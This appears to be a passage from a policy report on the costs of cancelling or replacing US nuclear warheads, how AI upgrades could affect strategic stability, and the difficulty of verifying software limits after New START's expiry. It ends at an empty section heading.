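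CBO's allowance for cost growth, an average for similar programmes, adds about 16 per cent to planned budgets. Sentinel's costs have grown by much more. Software can also run late, as Sentinel's has, so an estimate for an AI upgrade needs an allowance for cost growth too.

### What cancelling a warhead would save

The avoidable cost of a programme is the money the government would spend with it but not without it. To calculate this for a warhead, an analyst decides what the force must be able to do and for how long, for example arm 400 missiles for 30 years. The analyst then estimates all future spending with the new warhead and with the upgraded old one. Spending that appears in both totals cancels out. Money already spent doesn't count, because no decision can recover it.

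The full programme estimates for the W87-1 and W93 overstate what cancellation would save now, because they include money already provided, such as the roughly $2.9 billion from Congress in fiscal 2025 and 2026. NNSA's work on the two warheads from 2027 to 2031 would cost another $11.5 billion, according to its budget. This figure may be too low. The W87-1's budget rises by exactly 2 per cent every year, which looks more like an allowance for inflation than a plan for a programme that will enter production engineering in 2028.

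The table sorts the main costs by what would happen if the government cancelled both warheads.

| Cost | Effect of cancelling both warheads | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and building the W87-1 and W93 | Ends, apart from the cost of closing contracts | $11.5 billion in 2027–2031, and production after that |
| Re-entry shells for the two warheads | Mostly ends, though Britain will also use the Mark 7 | $841 million in 2027 for the Mark 7 |
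| Pit production | Some ends; much is deferred | $25.3 billion in 2027–2031 |
| Eventual replacements for old warheads | Deferred | No official estimate |
| Maintaining existing warheads | Stays, and may grow | $1.9 billion in 2027 |
| Uranium processing, computing and site security | Mostly stays | $290 million, $910 million and $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| Sentinel, submarines, bombers and NC3 | Stays | Most of CBO's total |

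The two warheads make up about 8 per cent of NNSA's planned weapons spending for 2027 to 2031. Adding all pit work brings the share to about 26 per cent. The financial case for upgrades therefore depends more on pit work than on the warheads.

How much pit spending the government could avoid is disputed. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets*, NNSA says that the W87-1 and W93 are "setting the pace and quantity for pit production now", but that later weapons will need new pits too. If so, cancelling both warheads would mainly postpone the spending. The government could postpone it for a long time, or build a smaller plant, if existing pits last more than a century and the laboratories can reuse many of those in storage. But it would still need some production capacity in case of an unexpected fault.

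Cancelling the W87-1 would also create costs. It is due to replace the W78, which NNSA will spend $123 million maintaining in 2027. If the Air Force kept the W78 for longer, that expense would continue and probably rise as more parts needed replacing. If it retired the W78 and relied on the W87-0, it could avoid much of this cost but would have fewer warheads to load. The net saving from cancellation therefore depends on which of these forces the government would keep.

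### The value of waiting

If AI helped engineers show that a warhead would stay reliable for another ten years, the government could postpone its replacement. Suppose the replacement costs $10 billion, and the government could earn or avoid paying 3 per cent interest a year on top of inflation. The cost in today's terms of buying it ten years from now is:

$10 billion / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $7.4 billion

If the government invested $7.4 billion today at that rate, it would have $10 billion, after inflation, when payment was due. Waiting therefore saves about $2.6 billion, although the government eventually buys the same warhead.

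The calculation assumes that the whole $10 billion falls due at the same time, that the price rises no faster than general inflation, that the real interest rate is 3 per cent, and that keeping the old warhead for the extra decade costs nothing. At a real rate of 2 per cent, the cost in today's terms would be $8.2 billion, and at 5 per cent, $6.1 billion.

The assumption that waiting costs nothing is the least realistic. A year's interest on $10 billion at 3 per cent is $300 million, so the government would save nothing by waiting if it had to spend an extra $300 million a year on inspections, spare parts and AI to keep the old warhead in service. A tool whose only benefit is delay saves money only if each year's extra cost of keeping the old weapon, including the tool, is less than a year's interest on the replacement's cost.

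The saving would also disappear if the replacement's price rose by 3 per cent a year above inflation. Waiting can raise the price because factories can close and experienced staff can retire in the meantime. Sentinel's estimated cost grew by about 16 per cent a year in constant prices between the 2020 estimate and the 2024 review, but this probably reflects poor early estimates more than the effect of waiting.

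Delay also has a benefit that the basic calculation leaves out, because an arms control agreement or better evidence about ageing could make the replacement unnecessary. If there were a one-in-four chance of this (again an assumption), the expected cost in today's terms would fall from $7.4 billion to $5.6 billion. But if engineers found a serious fault in year eight, they might have to build the replacement in a hurry, at a higher price.

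### Comparing three uses of AI

The example below uses invented figures to compare the savings from AI that substitutes for a new warhead, defers it or accelerates it. Prices are constant and the real interest rate is 3 per cent. The new warhead costs $10 billion if the government buys it now without AI. In each case, the AI tools cost $1 billion today, including testing and security.

| Path | Further assumptions | Calculation, in billions | Cost in today's terms |
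|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now without AI | None | 10 | $10.0 billion |
| Substitution | Refurbishing the old warhead costs $4 billion now and lets it serve as long as a new one | 4 + 1 | $5.0 billion |
| Ten-year deferral | Keeping the old warhead costs an extra $100 million a year | 7.4 + 0.9 + 1 | $9.3 billion |
| Acceleration | AI reduces the replacement's cost by 15 per cent | 8.5 + 1 | $9.5 billion |

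Substitution saves by far the most under these assumptions, but only because refurbishment is cheap. If refurbishment cost $9 billion, substitution would save nothing. If engineers could have refurbished the warhead without AI, the government would have spent only $4 billion, so the AI would have added $1 billion to the cost.

Deferral costs about as much as buying the warhead now. Spending a further $1 billion on experiments to test the AI's forecasts would raise the cost of deferral to about $10.3 billion, making it the more expensive option. The table slightly understates the case for deferral, though, because a warhead built ten years later will also reach the end of its life ten years later.

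Acceleration has the most uncertain effect on total spending. A 15 per cent saving is far smaller than the one NNSA claims for Aires Tide, but that vehicle has no nuclear parts. Faster development does little to reduce the cost of plutonium, guards or factory space. Acceleration would look better if several warhead programmes shared the tools, because each would bear only part of the $1 billion.

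But cheaper warheads can lead a government to buy more of them. Two warhead programmes at $8.5 billion each, plus $1 billion for shared AI tools, would cost $18 billion, compared with the original $10 billion. NNSA's budget already includes $100 million for future weapons in fiscal 2027 but nothing for them in later years, because officials have not settled what those weapons must do. If AI makes these projects feasible sooner, total spending could rise even if each project costs less.

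### Common errors

A proper comparison of Sentinel with Minuteman III would include all the parts, repairs, test missiles and maintainers needed to keep Minuteman III working until the chosen date. A common error is to compare Sentinel with a software contract alone. Sentinel costs about 4,500 times as much as the Air Force's $31 million supply-chain software for Minuteman III, but that software cannot replace a rocket motor or rebuild a silo.

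People also overlook the cost of checking and protecting AI. NNSA's 2027 budget request includes $1.5 billion for the science behind its weapon assessments, including two experimental test beds in Nevada, and $935 million for information technology and cybersecurity, up from $688 million. Most of this spending would go ahead without AI, so the cost of an upgrade should include only the extra experiments, secure computers and staff it requires.

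That extra amount is hard to estimate because NNSA has not fully estimated what its science will cost. GAO found that a 2024 plan listed 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years but did not fully assess the workforce, equipment and materials they would need. GAO recommended that NNSA complete the analysis. Until it does, no one can reliably estimate the cost of keeping old warheads or show that new ones would be cheaper.

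New warheads also have hidden costs. Tri-Valley CAREs argues that putting new pits in the W87-1 could cause technical problems and make the warhead harder to certify, possibly creating pressure to resume explosive testing. This risk is hard to price, but a comparison that includes the cost of validating AI should also include the cost of certifying new warhead parts.

A third error is to claim savings from work that will continue. The Uranium Processing Facility will make parts for the W87-1, but NNSA would still build it if that warhead were cancelled, because it replaces a 1940s plant that also serves other weapons. Spending on the El Capitan supercomputer and on guards at sites that would still store plutonium would also continue.

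Some apparent savings come from mixing incompatible figures. For example, subtracting Sentinel's $141 billion from CBO's $946 billion would give a meaningless result. The Sentinel figure is in 2020 prices and includes spending before 2025 and after 2034, while the CBO figure uses each year's prices and covers only 2025 to 2034.

### The debate in Congress

Congress sets NNSA's budget in two steps. A defence authorisation act sets policy and recommends amounts, and an appropriations act then provides the money. For fiscal 2027, the committees handling each step disagreed by billions of dollars. Neither bill had become law by 2 December, according to the Congressional Research Service.

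| Stage | NNSA weapons budget | Compared with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $27.4 billion | |
| Defence bill passed by the House | $27.6 billion | 1 per cent more |
| Defence bill from the Senate committee | $27.0 billion | 2 per cent less |
| House Appropriations Committee | $22.1 billion | 20 per cent less |
| Draft from Senate appropriators | $23.3 billion | 15 per cent less |

Both of the appropriators' figures are below the request but above the $20.4 billion of regular funding for 2026. They are below that year's total if the extra $3.9 billion from the 2025 law is counted. The House committee cited tight resources and noted that NNSA still had $2.6 billion it had not committed to contracts.

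Both sets of appropriators left the account that funds warhead programmes and maintenance uncut and found savings elsewhere in the weapons budget. The Senate draft also added money for the unrequested B94. The new warheads would continue, while some of the factories and research that support them would get less than NNSA wanted, which is almost the opposite of giving up a new warhead to pay for AI.

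The House defence bill would also require at least 180 pits a year by 2050, compared with the current goal of 80. The Senate committee's bill does not include this requirement. NNSA has studied producing up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River. Liang warns that costs could rise again if the goal is raised.

Supporters say the spending makes up for decades of neglect. Williams told the House that the country had lost essential production skills through past underinvestment, and that having two pit plants would prevent a single failure from stopping all production. He also pointed to his efforts to control costs, such as ordering a redesign of a planned lithium plant and asking companies for cheaper ideas after its price rose unacceptably. Supporters can add that nuclear forces take up only 8.4 per cent of planned defence spending over the ten years CBO examined, though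 critics can reply that the share was 3.9 per cent in 2014.

*DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the $7 billion increase for nuclear weapons under "the ugly", in a budget that also cuts basic science. NNSA's gains would come partly at the expense of cleaning up old weapons sites, for which funding would fall from $8.6 billion to $8.2 billion. This criticism concerns priorities as well as waste, since even a perfectly managed pit plant would take money from other uses.

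Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse, including the House proposal for 180 pits. The new majority is also unlikely to repeat the 2025 law, which Republicans passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain budget bills by simple majority. Without such a law, NNSA would depend on regular appropriations, where even Republican-led committees have offered it much less than it asked for.

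The change of control may not threaten the W87-1 or W93. The previous, Democratic administration also planned for both warheads and a goal of 80 pits a year, and President Trump can veto a bill that cancels them. In April Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said the President's $1.45 trillion defence request "defies the bounds of what is needed", but he was not speaking specifically about nuclear warheads. Closer scrutiny and slower growth look more likely than cancellation.

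Some of the reviews that Senate committees are seeking could help legislators assess AI upgrades. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on pit production and reuse, and wants GAO to review the W93 and NNSA's use of digital engineering. Senate appropriators want GAO to examine how NNSA weighs trade-offs in preparing its budget. NNSA must already send Congress regular cost reports on its weapons programmes. The new Congress could require each report to state how much the government would still have to spend if it cancelled the weapon.

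## Effects on the risk of war and arms racing

Cancelling a new warhead could save money but still make war more likely, depending on what the government bought instead. Rivals judge an arsenal largely by what it could do to their own nuclear forces. Software that finds hidden missiles may threaten those forces more than a new warhead would, while using software to keep an old warhead reliable adds little to the threat.

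### Three kinds of stability

Governments use the term "strategic stability" loosely, sometimes to mean little more than peaceful relations. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues for a narrower meaning, in which a nuclear relationship is stable if neither side has reason to change its force posture, including by using its weapons, out of fear that the other might strike first in a crisis.

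First-strike stability, the technical part of this, depends on how many of each side's weapons would survive an attack, and therefore on missile accuracy, silo hardness and the quality of missile defences.

Crisis stability also depends on people. Acton defines a crisis as stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first because it fears the other is about to. Panic, bad advice, a misunderstood message or ordinary precautions can make a crisis unstable even when both sides' forces are secure. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, points out that routine steps to prepare forces for war may work against diplomats' efforts to prevent it.

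Arms-race stability concerns the longer term. It exists when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to build more or better nuclear weapons because of the same fear.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how the fear of an attack can help to cause one. To use invented figures, suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its opponent struck first, but 80 if it struck first itself and the opponent retaliated with its surviving weapons. If *p* is the chance that the opponent is about to attack, the expected damage is 100*p* from waiting and 80 from striking, so striking first reduces the expected damage only if *p* is above 80 per cent. If better targeting cut the damage from retaliation to 20 units, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The opponent can do the same calculation, see that the country has more reason to attack, and move closer to attacking first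 itself, which raises *p*.

No leader would decide based on this calculation alone, and even 20 units could mean millions of deaths. Acton thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike.

States have changed their nuclear posture out of this kind of fear before. China's defence minister put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1969 because he expected a Soviet attack. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its coast. Neither episode led to the use of nuclear weapons.

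### Comparing the options

The table shows each option's effect on the three kinds of stability. The entries are judgements based mostly on theory, assuming that the rest of the force stays the same.

| Option | First-strike stability | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead that replaces a similar old one | Little change: as many of the opponent's weapons survive as before | Little change | Slightly worse: the opponent may doubt that the new warhead is only a replacement |
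| New warheads, several to each land-based missile | Worse: each missile threatens more silos and is a more valuable target | Worse: the owner has more to lose by waiting | Worse: the deployed force grows |
| AI maintenance | Little change: slightly more weapons work | Little change | Better if the government forgoes a new warhead as a result |
| AI targeting | Worse: fewer of the opponent's weapons survive | Worse: the opponent has reason to disperse its weapons or launch early | Worse: the opponent needs more weapons to keep the same number of survivors |
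| AI in warning and communications | Better: orders to retaliate get through | Better if leaders gain time; worse if they trust a false alarm | Better if planners need fewer spare weapons |
| AI that recommends or triggers a launch | Possibly better: retaliation is harder to prevent | Worse: an error could start a war | Uncertain: rivals may copy it |

The effect of a new warhead depends heavily on how the military deploys it. Suppose two countries have 400 silo-based missiles each, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 200 silos. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 400 with 267 missiles and keep 133 in reserve. The Obama administration gave a similar reason in 2010 for reducing each land-based missile to a single warhead. The W87-1 programme would make that reduction easier to reverse.

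In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) modelled American and Soviet forces and found that cuts alone did little for stability and might even reduce it. The types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. The model covers only the technical part of the problem, but its results are a reason not to assume that cancelling a warhead makes war less likely.

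### How an upgrade can alarm a rival more than a warhead

Suppose a rival has 100 mobile missiles and wants at least 50 to survive an attack. At present an attacker could find and destroy half of them, so the rival has just enough. If the attacker refurbishes its warheads, or builds new ones of the same power, about 50 missiles still survive. But if AI lets the attacker find and destroy 90 per cent of them, only ten survive. For 50 to survive, the rival would need 500 missiles.

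The rival could build those missiles, disperse the ones it has, or plan to launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Acton notes that dispersal makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, particularly if leaders give local commanders authority to fire. Launching early means relying on a warning that may be false.

How the threat from new warheads compares with the threat from AI upgrades depends on the target. A new warhead adds little to the threat against a hidden missile, because the attacker still can't find it. A silo is easy to find, and its owner may have as much to fear from a more powerful warhead as from better guidance.

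AI targeting could also help conventional weapons threaten a nuclear force. Acton reports that potential American adversaries worry about precise conventional weapons destroying their missiles before launch and missile defences intercepting the rest. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) add that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. A government that gave up a new warhead but bought better sensors for its conventional forces could therefore leave a rival feeling less secure than before.

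**Must the ability be real?** Acton's definitions cover perceived incentives as well as actual ones, and there is some historical support for this. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. According to Acton, this seems to have contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. The case is weaker evidence for what happens when the ability itself is imaginary, because the American advantage in weapons was real even though the attack was only a plan.

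Fears about new weapons are often exaggerated. In *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, Tracy studied four Russian weapons first used in battle in Ukraine and found that analysts had misjudged all of them. Ukrainian air defences intercepted hypersonic missiles that many had expected to be unstoppable, while cheap guidance kits for glide bombs proved more effective than expected, as he explained in Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026). He argues that weapons usually come to seem normal once armies have used them. Four weapons in one war are a small sample, though he also cites older cases such as poison gas. His theory is less reassuring about AI targeting of nuclear forces, because nobody can watch such a system fail in battle without a nuclear war or something close to one. Misjudgments about it may therefore never be corrected through use.

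A rival has reason to doubt that a warhead upgrade described as maintenance adds no counterforce capability, because the W76-1 life extension included a fuze that made the warhead more effective against hardened targets. A Russian institute noticed the American debate about the fuze, but this is weak evidence of what Russian planners believed and doesn't show that they changed their forces.

Maintenance is not perfectly neutral either. If a warhead that reaches its target has a 94 per cent chance of destroying it, raising reliability from 80 to 90 per cent raises the overall chance of destroying the target from 75 to 85 per cent. AI could add much more than that by finding a previously hidden missile. However, a rival can count silos and satellites from space but can't see whether a computer model is predicting cable faults or choosing targets. If it assumes the model is choosing targets,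 AI maintenance may provoke some of the same reactions as AI targeting.

### Why confidence in retaliation matters

The essays by Tracy and by Trinkunas and Lin appeared in Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, wrote its essay on AI.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states will take more risks with AI if they doubt their ability to retaliate. A state that might lose its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of a war has more reason to automate warning and launch than a confident state, which can leave them to people and older equipment. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted to automate, and that the same temptation may help to explain Russian interest in uncrewed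 nuclear submarines and bombers. Autocrats might also prefer algorithms to officers whose loyalty they doubt.

If Horowitz is right, AI targeting could endanger the country that buys it. The better the United States becomes at finding a rival's missiles, the more reason the rival has to automate its warning and launch systems. A fault in those systems could launch missiles at the United States.

Horowitz also expects the danger to change as people get used to the technology. At first they trust a new tool too much. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even though it has improved, and their trust matches its performance only later. A warning officer could accept a false alarm out of overconfidence in the software, or distrust the software and ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt might be useful in warning, because it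 keeps people checking.

The best evidence for Horowitz's account of overconfidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one he cites, people who monitored a system without help did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The participants were not deciding whether missiles were incoming, and Horowitz accepts that no empirical evidence yet settles how AI affects nuclear stability. His link between confidence and risk-taking is a theory that fits a few cases, and Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons could have other causes.

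Trinkunas and Lin describe the contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. They summarise an essay on psychology in which Rose McDermott argues that leaders under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts and that new technologies will probably make this worse. Psychologists have a great deal of evidence for such shortcuts in ordinary decisions but much less from nuclear crises. Trinkunas and Lin also warn that hackers might cut nuclear forces off from their leaders or corrupt the information that leaders receive.

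The historian Francis Gavin doubts that weapons technology has much to do with the causes of war. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), he argues that Schelling and his colleagues misread the past. They thought mobilisation timetables had forced governments into the First World War, whereas most historians now think it resulted from deliberate political decisions. Pearl Harbor surprised the US Navy, but American officials already knew that their demands on Japan made war likely. Superpower relations improved after 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and deteriorated in the 1970s, after the treaties that many people credit with creating stability.

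Gavin's history is a good reason to doubt that a new sensor or warhead could start a war by itself. But Acton had already answered part of this criticism in 2013. He accepts that politics is the main cause of conflict, and claims only that leaders already close to war should not feel extra pressure to shoot first. The early twentieth century is also a poor guide to a war in which leaders might have 15 minutes to respond.

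Gavin raises another problem with the United States giving up counterforce. American leaders pursued it partly to protect European allies, who might otherwise have built their own nuclear weapons. Making American forces less threatening could therefore worry Germany even if it reassured Russia.

### When one state leads in AI

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation goes further than Horowitz and argues that a large lead in AI could let one state disarm another. He thinks a disarming strike has so far been too expensive, and that cheap AI engineering could change that. Pimpale also wrote the longer scenario of a disarming strike in the 2030s, so the two forecasts are not independent.

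His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the state with the interceptors could afford to stop the missiles that survived its first strike.

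That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of only about tenfold in the cost of military hardware, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even tenfold looks optimistic given his figures for two American rocket companies. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there, because production includes engineers' time and expensive low-volume components, but materials, welding and launches would still cost money.

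The analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more confident in deterrence. In a March 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on how AI "won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)", they argue that as long as deterrence holds, a state with a large economic and military lead in AI still can't simply dominate a nuclear-armed rival. They agree with Pimpale about the stakes, since a state that did escape retaliation could threaten its rivals almost at will.

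Horowitz gives practical reasons to think that countries will still be able to retaliate. An attacker would have to hit every mobile launcher before it moved, and following submarines would take a very large number of sensors. Small underwater drones also have limited power and communicate poorly. He adds that these obstacles would shrink if batteries, communications and AI all advanced faster than most experts expect. Trinkunas and Lin point to cheap countermeasures, which they compare to the lasers and umbrellas that Hong Kong protesters used to defeat surveillance cameras in 2019.

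These replies are more convincing about whether a disarming strike would work than about how a frightened government would behave. Pimpale expects major powers to react before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. They might enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, or sabotage the leading country's chip supply and AI training. The Cuban case suggests such reactions are possible. A rival that is sure its tunnels and submarines would survive a strike has less reason to panic, so here too, confidence in retaliation matters more than the exact state of the technology.

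### Does faster design deter rivals or start a race?

NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, expects rivals to give up on exotic weapons if the United States can answer them quickly. Suppose a rival takes ten years to develop a new weapon, and the United States needs another ten to respond once it appears. The rival then has an advantage for ten years. If AI and faster factories cut the American response to four years, the rival may decide the weapon isn't worth the expense.

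Developing weapons faster helps only if the rival remains slow. If the rival also learns to develop weapons in four years, 20 years would allow five rounds of new weapons instead of two. Each side would also have less warning of what the other might field, and might start responding to a weapon the other had not decided to build.

Williams's claim is hard to test because there is little evidence of weapons that governments decided not to build. His opponents have a better historical example, though it concerns a deployed weapon rather than the speed of design. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, describes how American officials assumed that the Soviet Union could not match their small warheads for a generation. Lin calls this mistake the "fallacy of the last move",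 the belief that an opponent won't respond. The Soviets soon matched them, and because Soviet missiles could lift more, they could carry more warheads each. Both arsenals grew, and each side became able to destroy the other's silos with a fraction of its missiles.

Gavin describes a similar shift after the arms control treaties of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on numbers and competed on quality instead. The United States spent heavily on stealth, accuracy and speed. AI-aided design would suit that sort of competition well.

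Even so, a race in design need not lead to war. Britain and France raced intensely to build up their navies in the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other. Gavin also cites a history of the Soviet-American competition, based on classified documents, which largely rejects arms racing as the explanation for what each side deployed. If governments choose weapons mainly for political or bureaucratic reasons, faster American design might not deter or provoke rivals much.

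Countries' current behaviour offers little support for Williams's view. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more weapons because each perceives gaps in its deterrent. Kimball works for the Arms Control Association, which favours new restraints. The three countries made many of these plans before NNSA set up its rapid-development team in 2025, so it is too early to judge the team's effect.

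The government could make Williams's claim more believable by waiting to build new designs until a rival deployed something that required them. Building each new weapon as soon as its design is ready would look to a rival much like an ordinary arms race.

### Better warning and forces that can survive

AI is most likely to reduce the risk of war where it helps a country to wait. In the earlier calculation, an opponent that expected 80 units of retaliation had much less reason to strike first than one that expected 20. Better communications with submarines help to keep the expected retaliation high, because more of the surviving crews would receive their orders. The country that owns the submarines also has less need to act on an uncertain warning.

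Horowitz agrees that recognising a launch sooner could give leaders more time. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that AI could also help staff pick out the important information in a crisis, and that good cyber defence would let leaders get clear orders to their forces. Experts interviewed by NTI (2025) expressed similar hopes.

Past false alarms suggest that time and an independent check are valuable. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was an error and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. But the episode also supports keeping people like Petrov in that role, and it does not show that AI would have done better. Trinkunas and Lin think that hardwired warning systems with human operators worked well in the Cold War and arguably need no improvement. Horowitz notes that anyone who attributes the absence of accidental nuclear war to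 luck should worry about making those systems more complex.

War games could test some of these ideas, but nobody can fully simulate a real crisis. For this reason, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient."

Some changes would give leaders more time without any AI. Trinkunas and Lin propose giving up land-based missiles and relying on submarines and aircraft, so that the United States could wait until nuclear warheads had landed before retaliating. Like Spaulding's similar proposal, this would make the W87-1 unnecessary, but the country would depend more on the oceans staying hard to search.

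Rivals may still object to some improvements in warning. A satellite network that detects launches might also track mobile missiles, and its owner would struggle to prove that it didn't. Radio links to submarines worry rivals less, because they help a country retaliate without helping it find anyone else's weapons. A government that wanted the benefits of AI while alarming its rivals as little as possible could start with those links.

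## Verifying and limiting upgrades made in software

A government that gives up a new warhead may want its rivals to do the same, and each side will want evidence that the other has complied. Past arms control treaties provided this by limiting large objects that satellites could photograph and inspectors could count, but an AI upgrade may leave nothing to photograph or count.

### What New START counted

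New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted each re-entry vehicle on a missile (the shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere) as one warhead. The treaty also counted each bomber as one, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons, because the weapons were normally in storage and inspectors would have found none on board. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes estimates of more than 1,700 deployed warheads for each country. Because of the bomber rule, those estimates are not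 by themselves evidence of cheating.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, which were covered to hide their design. The other eight were at sites that held only non-deployed systems. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it.

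Ten inspections a year could not catch every violation. In an invented example, a country at the warhead limit has 400 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 40 of them, or 80 extra warheads in all. Inspectors who chose missiles at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing every overloaded missile in one year, and about a 12 per cent chance over two years. The country would run a growing risk of being caught for about 5 per cent more warheads. Morić and Korda add that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of cheating.

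The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the 1991 START treaty restricted the quality of weapons more than New START did, according to *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020). Between them, they attributed warheads to each type of missile according to its lifting power and flight-test history, banned the encryption of data that missiles transmit during tests, and let monitors stay permanently at the gates of missile factories in Votkinsk and in Magna, Utah. New START required the United States and Russia to share data from only five flight tests a year, because it did not limit new types of missile. It explicitly permitted modernisation within the numerical limits.

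The United States could therefore fit new fuzes to its W76 warheads while New START was in force without changing its declared total. An inspector would have counted an old W76 and a refitted one as one warhead each, even though the refitted one was much more likely to destroy a silo. Better targeting software would not have changed the count either.

### The position since February 2026

New START had largely stopped working before it expired. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) states that Russia had not allowed American inspections since 2022. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty, then stopped providing data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data in response. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits. In January 2025 the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had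 not exceeded them on a large scale, so for a few years intelligence alone was apparently enough to rule out a major violation.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day an American under secretary of state told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", RFE/RL reported. The administration wants China to take part, but China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

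Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that his country would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, but an American official said later in February that he was not aware of one, according to the news item *State Department Official*. In August, after six months without limits, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments had no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

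On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. No treaty now limits the long-range weapons of the United States or Russia, and neither country has to admit inspectors. Morić and Korda estimate that the two countries could roughly double their deployed warheads within a few years by loading stored ones onto existing missiles. When Morić and Korda wrote in November 2025, the two countries were still notifying each other before launching ballistic missiles, under a 1988 agreement.

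### Why software is hard to inspect

A trained AI model, unlike a warhead, can be in many places at once, because engineers can copy it as easily as any other file. If a treaty banned a type of targeting software, they could delete it before an inspection and restore it that evening from a drive in another building. They could also change permitted software overnight, so an inspector's findings would soon be out of date.

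Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of a software file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. On their next visit they could confirm that the file was the same, but they could not rule out other versions elsewhere. Legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint, so a country that froze its warning software to satisfy inspectors could not fix newly discovered security flaws without calling the inspectors back.

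Even inspectors with access to the file might not be able to tell what the model was for. A model that counts lorries in satellite images of ports could, with some retraining, detect missile launchers. A language model that summarises maintenance records could also summarise intelligence reports on targets. A treaty banning every model capable of military use would cover much of the software industry.

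Inspection would also expose secrets. Someone who could run a country's targeting model could test thousands of images until they found a disguise that fooled it. An attacker with access to warning software would learn how to hide a launch or simulate one. New START dealt with a similar problem by letting the host cover its re-entry vehicles, so that inspectors learned their number but not their design. Cryptographers can prove some facts about a program without revealing it, but they need a precise mathematical statement to prove, unlike "this model cannot help to find a submarine".

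*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticises research on new technology and arms control for focusing almost entirely on transparency and neglecting the extra security risks. This criticism applies strongly to AI, because details that would reassure an inspector would often also help an attacker.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, would suit AI, though some people hope for one. Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them, while private companies lead AI research and sell the results for many purposes. The roundtable's report suggests building confidence in small steps instead.

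### The visible signs of a new warhead

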